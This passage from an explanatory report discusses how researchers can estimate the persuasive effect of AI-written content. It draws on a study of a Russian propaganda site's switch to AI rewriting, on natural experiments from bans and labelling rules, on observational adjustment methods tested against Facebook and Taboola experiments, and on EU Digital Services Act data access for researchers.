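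| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Copied articles, largely from The Gateway Pundit and RT | Rewrote articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media |
| Articles per day | – | 2.4 times as many |
| Breadth of topics (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
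| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The last four rows compare June with October, using a model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fits the description.

The rise in output is large, but its estimated size depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. The site had slowed down sharply in the two months before it adopted AI, so Wack and colleagues compared the new output with the busier period before that. The slowdown might mean the operators were also reorganising in other ways, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes. The study also has no comparison site that never adopted AI. It treats the adoption date as a cut-off, but the operators chose that date themselves, and this kind of sorting weakens such a design.

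Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as the article covers more topics more evenly. Wack and colleagues averaged the entropy of each article, so the increase of about 55% shows that individual articles became more mixed. A site could cover 28 subjects in 28 articles, one subject in each, and its average entropy would still be zero. The new sources and the shift towards guns and crime are better evidence that the site as a whole broadened or changed its coverage. The Hamas attack on Israel came 17 days after the switch, but the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after adjustment for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

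To study persuasion, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked participants how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *p*-value of 0.513 implies the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 0.05 in either direction.

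The adoption date therefore provides evidence about production, while the evidence about persuasion comes from the survey of paid readers. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of AI writing, because the articles from the two periods also came from different sources. With only ten articles from each period, a few unusually strong or weak ones could also affect the comparison.

Neither part measures the site's own audience. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the operation's false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, but that was one of a small number of invented stories. The AI-rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine, so publishing 2.4 times as many of them may have made the site more convincing without attracting many more readers. In *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan,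 2025), Wack suspects that the campaign's focus led the study to understate AI's impact, but adds that the results don't apply to campaigns run in other contexts.

### Which events could isolate AI content

A ban on an AI model should reduce AI-written posts in one country but not in its neighbours, though people can evade it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell substantially after Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, but soon recovered as Italians got around the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the same ban caused an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity in software development, and warns that people who evaded it dilute the estimate. Neither result concerns persuasion. To measure persuasion with a ban, an evaluator would first have to show that it reduced the number of AI-written posts people saw.

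The release of a model can also serve as a natural experiment, because it increases the amount of AI-written content. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a study by Shin and Kim of more than 820,000 complaints about financial companies, in which the AI-assisted share rose from almost nothing to about 5% after ChatGPT's release. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that 56% of the complaints that were probably AI-written won compensation, compared with 37% of the human-written ones. Winning compensation is real persuasion, but people chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have had stronger cases.

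The release date could provide a test that avoids this choice. If AI caused the whole 19-point gap, the success rate for all complaints should have risen by about 1 point (0.05 × 19). A sample of this size could detect that rise, but a change in the economy or in company policy could also cause one. Shin and Kim also ran an experiment in which rewriting complaints with ChatGPT raised participants' ratings of the complaints' chance of success from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. Neither the complaint data nor the experiment involved a recommendation algorithm that selected the audience.

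Labelling rules have produced the most studies. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) used Kickstarter's August 2023 rule that creators must disclose how they use AI. Compared with other projects, AI-related ones raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers after the rule. This is a large effect on real spending, but the estimate assumes that the AI projects before and after the rule were alike. Wang and Liang identified these projects by keywords, so the rule may have changed which projects they counted if it prompted reluctant creators to mention AI.

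Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, studied TikTok posts before and after the platform required AI labels. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports a sample of 1,135,817 posts and a 7% to 8% fall in likes. The fall may partly reflect lower reach, and likes don't measure persuasion.

Studying a labelling rule would measure the effect of the label, since the content stays the same. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect of AI labels on persuasion, so opinions might hardly move after such a rule even if AI content were highly persuasive. The European Union's new rules also don't allow a sharp before-and-after comparison. Providers of AI systems have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found platform labels on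 only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on high-risk topics. Platforms labelled 61% of the researchers' own uploads that carried standard AI markers. Differences between labelled and unlabelled posts would therefore partly reflect how easily platforms can detect the content.

Ranking changes are a better source of variation in exposure, but X's new weights in August 2026 show two problems. A change that reaches every user at once leaves no comparison group, and it promotes or demotes human-made posts along with AI-made ones. A platform could solve the first problem by introducing the change in randomly chosen regions at different times. Solving the second would require a change that affected only AI-made posts, and therefore an accurate way to identify them.

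An outage at an AI company is sudden and usually unrelated to politics, so it could show how much a network of automated accounts depends on that company's model. It is less useful for measuring persuasion, because a six-hour outage covers only about 4% of a week and the effects of earlier posts carry over into it, as they do when a platform switches a tool on and off.

None of the studies of bans, releases and labels measured whether AI-made content changed the opinions of people whose feeds had selected it for them. To measure this, a researcher needs a survey that is already running before a ban or staggered launch, rather than one that asks people afterwards what they used to think. The survey has to ask about several issues regularly and have permission to record what participants see. The earlier answers will show whether opinions in the affected and unaffected groups had been changing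 in parallel before the event.

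## Adjust observational data and test the adjustment

Most evaluators have neither an experiment nor a suitable outside event, but they may have a record of who saw an AI-written post, some facts about those people and a survey of their opinions. They can then use statistical adjustment, which compares viewers with non-viewers who resemble them. Researchers have tested this method on Facebook data where an experiment had already measured the true effect. The adjusted estimates were close to the experimental result in one large test and badly wrong in another.

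### Compare people who had the same chance of seeing the post

The simplest adjustment is matching. For each person who saw the post, the evaluator finds someone of the same age, region and earlier opinion who didn't, then averages the differences in later opinion across the pairs. Exact matches become hard to find as the evaluator adds traits, because 20 yes-or-no traits make over a million combinations.

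A propensity score reduces all these traits to one number, a person's chance of seeing the post given their traits X:

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X)

An evaluator can use it as follows:

1. Collect traits that people had before the post appeared. Leave out anything the post could have changed, such as whether they now follow the account.
2. Fit a model that predicts from these traits who saw the post.
3. Sort people into groups with similar predicted chances.
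4. Within each group, subtract the non-viewers' average opinion from the viewers'.
5. Average these differences, weighting each group by its share of all viewers.
6. Check that viewers and non-viewers in the same group have similar traits, and improve the model if they don't.

In this invented example, the post raises agreement by 2 points:

| Chance of seeing the post | Viewers who agree | Non-viewers who agree | Difference |
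|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% of 100 | 30% of 900 | 2 points |
| 50% | 52% of 500 | 50% of 500 | 2 points |
| 90% | 72% of 900 | 70% of 100 | 2 points |

Without adjustment, 62.7% of viewers and 39.3% of non-viewers agree, a gap of 23 points. The weighted average of the last column gives the correct gap, 2 points.

The method works only if two conditions hold. First, the evaluator must have measured every cause of exposure that also affects opinion, so that only chance determines which of two people with the same score sees the post. Second, for every kind of person who saw the post, there must be similar people who did not, which statisticians call overlap. In the original tram story, the feed showed the post to every enthusiast and no motorist, so no viewer had a comparable non-viewer and no adjustment could have worked.

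Ranking algorithms make both conditions harder to meet. They choose viewers using data that outsiders don't have, and the more sharply they sort people, the fewer unexposed people resemble the viewers.

### When past behaviour removed most of the bias

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, tested adjustment on the spread of links on Facebook. For a small random share of pairs of users and links, Facebook had withheld news-feed posts in which a friend shared the link. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

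Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with ordinary cases in which users hadn't seen a friend share the link. They adjusted this comparison using different sets of traits.

| What the model adjusted for | Estimated increase in sharing | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22 times | 231% |
| Those, plus friends, account age and general activity | 20 times | 195% |
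| All of those, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 times | 71% |
| Basic traits and activity, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
| Everything above | 7.4 times | 10% |

Adjusting for one closely related behaviour, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, made the largest difference. Adjusting for this and the basic traits removed 91% of the bias. The full model, with more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour, removed 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Both researchers had financial interests in Facebook, though it isn't obvious which result would have suited the company.

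The 320% overstatement applies to the ratio. In absolute terms, the naive estimate was only 13% too high (0.126 percentage points instead of 0.111), because people rarely share a link that no friend has shown them. The absolute error can be much larger for opinions, which people often hold before they see a post. For example, half the viewers of a post about a carbon tax may have already supported the tax, and a careless comparison can count all of their support as an effect of the post.

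### Why new and rare behaviour is harder

The good results came mostly from popular websites. The most popular tenth of websites accounted for over 58% of exposures, and among the least popular fifth, every version of the adjustment left a similar, large bias. If hardly anyone has shared a website's links before, past sharing can't identify the people who would have shared them anyway. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against assuming that the adjustment will work as well for rare or new behaviours.

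How far the warning applies to AI content depends on how people come to see it. When an established account starts using AI to write about gun control, there are already years of records of how its audience reacted to the account and the subject. A network of AI-run accounts created last week has no such history, and if its posts are spread over hundreds of small accounts, each account may never build up much. The closest case to this in the table is the model without same-website sharing, which used thousands of other behaviours and still overstated the ratio by 71%.

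An evaluator measuring persuasion can partly replace the missing history with a survey that asks for people's opinions on the issue before the post appears. Those opinions are the closest equivalent to past sharing from the same website. They help even if the account is new, as long as the issue is not also new. They won't capture everything, since two people with the same opinion of a carbon tax may differ in how ready they are to change their minds.

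### Why adjustment failed for ads

A harder test of adjustment comes from advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), one of whom worked for Meta, analysed 663 large Facebook ad experiments, following up an earlier study of 15. They had over 5,000 traits for each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to take the action the advertiser wanted.

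The researchers ignored each advertiser's control group and compared people who saw the ad with people who could have seen it but didn't. They tried propensity scores and a newer method, double machine learning, which combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys, so that errors in either model affect the estimate less. The table gives median lifts. Lift is the percentage by which the ad raised an outcome among the people who saw it.

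| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity scores | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and other early steps | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Adding to a basket and other middle steps | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Purchases, registrations and app launches | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Even the better method made the typical ad look almost five times as effective at producing purchases and similar outcomes as it was.

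Part of the difference from Eckles and Bakshy's result comes from how people were exposed. A friend's post reaches people who share the friend's tastes, and past sharing measures those tastes well. An ad reaches someone by winning an auction against competing ads that change from hour to hour. Gordon and colleagues recorded many of their user traits on the Sunday before a campaign, but the median campaign lasted 30 days. People who spent more time online during those days had more chances both to see the ad and to buy something. Overlap was also poorer, since 77% of eligible users in the median experiment saw the ad, and adjustment worked better when that share was lower.

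The size of the true effect may matter just as much. Any adjustment has to estimate how often viewers would have acted without the message. Eckles and Bakshy's best model put this rate at 0.0175% when the true figure was 0.0192%, about 9% too low. That error hardly matters when exposure makes sharing almost seven times as likely. But if an ad raises purchases by 5%, the same error turns the estimate into 1.05 / 0.91 ≈ 1.15, a 15% lift, which is three times the true effect. The medians in the table imply that double machine learning underestimated the rate without the message by roughly 15% for purchases and 30% for page views. These errors were larger than Eckles and Bakshy's, but by much less than the final results suggest.

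Persuasion is usually closer to the ad case. Suppose 50% of viewers would agree with a post's claim without seeing it, and the post raises this to 51%. An adjustment that underestimates the 50% by 9%, putting it at 45.5%, gives an effect of 5.5 points instead of 1. Recommended posts from accounts a user doesn't follow also reach people much as ads do, through predictions made at the moment of display. Adjustment will therefore probably rule out very large effects more reliably than it measures small ones.

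### AI images and their siblings on Taboola

Researchers can match messages instead of people. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) matched ads on Taboola, which places ads on news websites. In the summer of 2023, Taboola released a free tool that makes ad images with Stable Diffusion 2 and captions with GPT-3.5. The study focuses on the images.

Advertisers who choose AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared only "sibling ads". These came from the same advertiser and campaign, started on the same day and linked to the same web page, but some had AI-made images and others had human-made ones. When one sibling stopped running, the researchers ignored later data for the rest, because advertisers tend to keep successful ads running longer. This left 4,633 ads in 1,186 groups, from 202 advertisers.

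Ads with AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, 17% higher than the 0.65% for ads with human-made images. Comparing sibling ads within the same group removed this difference. With further controls for price, wording and visual features, AI images had about 4% lower odds of a click, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 6% higher. The raw difference could arise if AI images got more of their views in campaigns that attracted many clicks anyway.

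The paper's main claim is that people are more likely to click on AI images that don't look AI-made. Among images that raters judged definitely human-made, the AI ones had about 33% higher odds of a click. Among those judged definitely AI-made, the AI ones had about 21% lower odds. But nobody assigned these appearances at random, and an image that looks artificial may have other faults that the controls missed.

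Taboola owns the tool, so it has an interest in the result. It also supplied the data and publicised the findings itself in January 2026, as PPC Land reports. The main result, no clear difference, is at least less favourable to the tool than the raw figures.

Even when the ads are matched, the algorithm may show them to different kinds of people, and this divergent delivery could affect the comparison. Exner and colleagues reply that advertisers care about the combined effect of image and targeting, that Taboola knows less about users than Meta does, and that the results held in the first few days, before the algorithm had learned much about each ad. The results from those first days are the best evidence that targeting didn't drive the overall result.

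They also say that the two kinds of image received similar numbers of views, but this is less convincing. They estimate that AI images got about 27% fewer views a day, with a *p*-value of 0.06, which just misses significance but is far from evidence of equality. Even equal numbers wouldn't establish that the viewers were alike. The study is therefore a good guide to what those advertisers gained in clicks from AI images in 2023, but it provides little evidence about the images' effect on a fixed audience and none about whether they changed anyone's mind.

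### Test an outcome the message could not have changed

An adjusted estimate can be wrong without any visible sign, so evaluators have to test the adjustment. One way is to apply it to an outcome that the message couldn't have affected. Eckles and Bakshy cite a 2008 study in which Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher used this idea on social networks, looking for "implausible" effects of friends on acne, height and headaches. If a method finds that height spreads between friends, its results for obesity can't be trusted either.

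For a post about the tram line, the best such outcome is support for the line before the post appeared. If researchers had surveyed people twice beforehand, they could adjust for the first answer and test the adjustment on the second. Suppose that, after adjustment, viewers were 4 points more supportive than non-viewers in the second survey and 6 points more supportive after the post appeared. Then most of the 6-point gap probably isn't persuasion. Subtracting the 4 leaves an estimated effect of 2 points, but this is correct only if the bias stayed the same between those two measurements, which is the parallel-trends assumption again.

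Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because some hidden trait might affect how people respond to current news about the tram without having affected their earlier answers.

### Ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden trait's influence would have to be to explain away the estimated effect. If the trait is yes-or-no and has the same effect on viewers and non-viewers, the bias is again how much more common the trait is among viewers than among non-viewers with the same propensity score, multiplied by how much it raises agreement. Suppose the adjusted effect of an AI-written post is 3 points. A trait that raises agreement by 30 points would account for all of it if the trait were 10 percentage points more common among viewers, while a trait that raises agreement by 10 points would have to be 30 percentage points more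 common.

Evaluators can judge whether such a trait is plausible by comparing it with the traits they have measured. If the strongest measured trait, say party allegiance, differs by 4 percentage points within groups and raises agreement by 20 points, leaving it out would create a bias of 0.8 points. A hidden trait would have to create nearly four times that bias to account for the whole estimate.

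This comparison can falsely reassure an evaluator who has measured only weak predictors. In the Facebook study, the estimate was 22 times after adjusting for age and gender, and 20 times after adding friends and activity. An analyst with only this basic data might have thought the estimate was stabilizing, but adjusting for past sharing from the same website then cut it to less than 9.

### Calculate bounds instead of one estimate

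Sometimes the data can't identify an effect but can put bounds on it. In the earlier example of a post that persuaded nobody, 500 of 900 viewers (55.6%) agreed with the post. Without it, anywhere from none to all of them might have agreed, so the effect on viewers lies between −44.4 and +55.6 percentage points. If the evaluator assumes that the post turned nobody against its claim, the range narrows to between 0 and +55.6. These bounds are valid but too wide to be useful, and narrowing them further requires stronger assumptions.

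Shalizi and Thomas proved that hidden similarity between friends makes it impossible to determine from ordinary data how strongly they influence each other. In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2013) found assumptions that let them instead estimate the least influence that could have produced the data, whatever fixed traits the friends share.

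Suppose Alice and Bob each post for or against the tram every week for four weeks, and Alice might influence Bob. Alice's record is against, for, against, against. If her habits are stable, the record against, against, for, against was equally likely, because it starts the same way and contains the same switches in a different order. So if Bob ignores Alice, they should switch in the same direction between weeks two and three as often as in opposite directions, counting only pairs in which at least one person ends on the side they started on. If many people like Bob copy their friends a week late, opposite switches become more common, an imbalance that fixed similarity between friends cannot produce.

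Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried this test on a version of Shalizi and Thomas's simulation, in which nobody influenced anybody but a different, popular test had still found influence. Among 400,000 pairs of records, 1,499 switched in the same direction and 1,493 in opposite directions. That difference is well within chance, so Ver Steeg and Galstyan's test correctly found no sign of influence.

The method requires each person's chance of switching to stay the same over time, apart from any influence by the friend. This is a serious problem on a ranked feed, because if the algorithm shows Alice and Bob the same AI-written post in week three, both may switch without either influencing the other. An election campaign would also change people's habits from week to week, so the bounds are more believable for slow changes in quiet periods than for the spread of a campaign's messages.

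### Which records the adjustment needs

Gordon and colleagues think their failure came more from their data than from their method. They argue that to adjust properly, researchers need to model the chance that an ad enters an auction, the chance that it then wins, and the chance that the user is actually shown it. They describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system to record this information and accurately recovered an experiment's result without using its control group. The study supports their view, but it is only one case.

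For an AI-written post in a feed, the equivalent records would be:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each occasion when the post was a candidate, including those when it didn't appear | Identifies non-viewers who could have seen it |
| Its score and its competitors' scores each time | Separates near misses from cases where it had no chance |
| The user data behind the scores, as they stood at that moment | Captures interests that changed during the campaign |
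| Position, time on screen and number of views | Distinguishes exposure from delivery |
| Version of the ranking algorithm, and any platform test the user was in | Reveals changes in exposure unrelated to the user's interests |
| How the author made the post | Avoids relying on an AI detector |
| Opinions before and after, linked to the same user with consent | Measures persuasion instead of engagement |

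Platforms don't usually keep all of this. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Keeping the records for a random sample of users would take much less space, but a platform willing to do that could usually run a lift test with less effort.

### What researchers can obtain under Article 40

Researchers in the European Union no longer depend entirely on platforms to share data voluntarily. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires services with over 45 million EU users to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections. Researchers can get this data in two ways.

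Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data under Article 40(12). They can get posts and visible counts of likes and shares, but not a list of who saw each post. In March 2026, Snurblog reported that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The EU has enforced the rules on public data by fining X, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

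Exposure logs aren't public, so an evaluator would need the second route, Article 40(4). A national regulator must first approve the researcher and the project, then ask the platform for the data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, be independent of commercial interests and keep the data strictly secure. They must apply separately for each platform, but needn't be based in the EU. The data must also be necessary and proportionate to the research, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, which handles most of the large platforms. A study of AI-written election propaganda could qualify, but an agency's test of its own ads could not, because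 the agency has a commercial interest.

Regulators had received 49 applications through this route by 19 May 2026, and Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Almost four months later, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven counts.

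Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the three services must comply with the Digital Services Act's strictest rules by January 2027. This could eventually help researchers study chatbot advice and AI-written forum replies as well as posts in feeds.

But Article 40(4) covers only data that a platform holds, so researchers can't use it to get auction records that the platform never kept. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these catalogues as superficial so far, and applicants often have to guess what data exists. Records of the platforms' own A/B tests may be the most valuable data to request, since researchers could reuse them as Aral and Eckles proposed. Researchers asked for access to such records when the EU was drafting the detailed rules.
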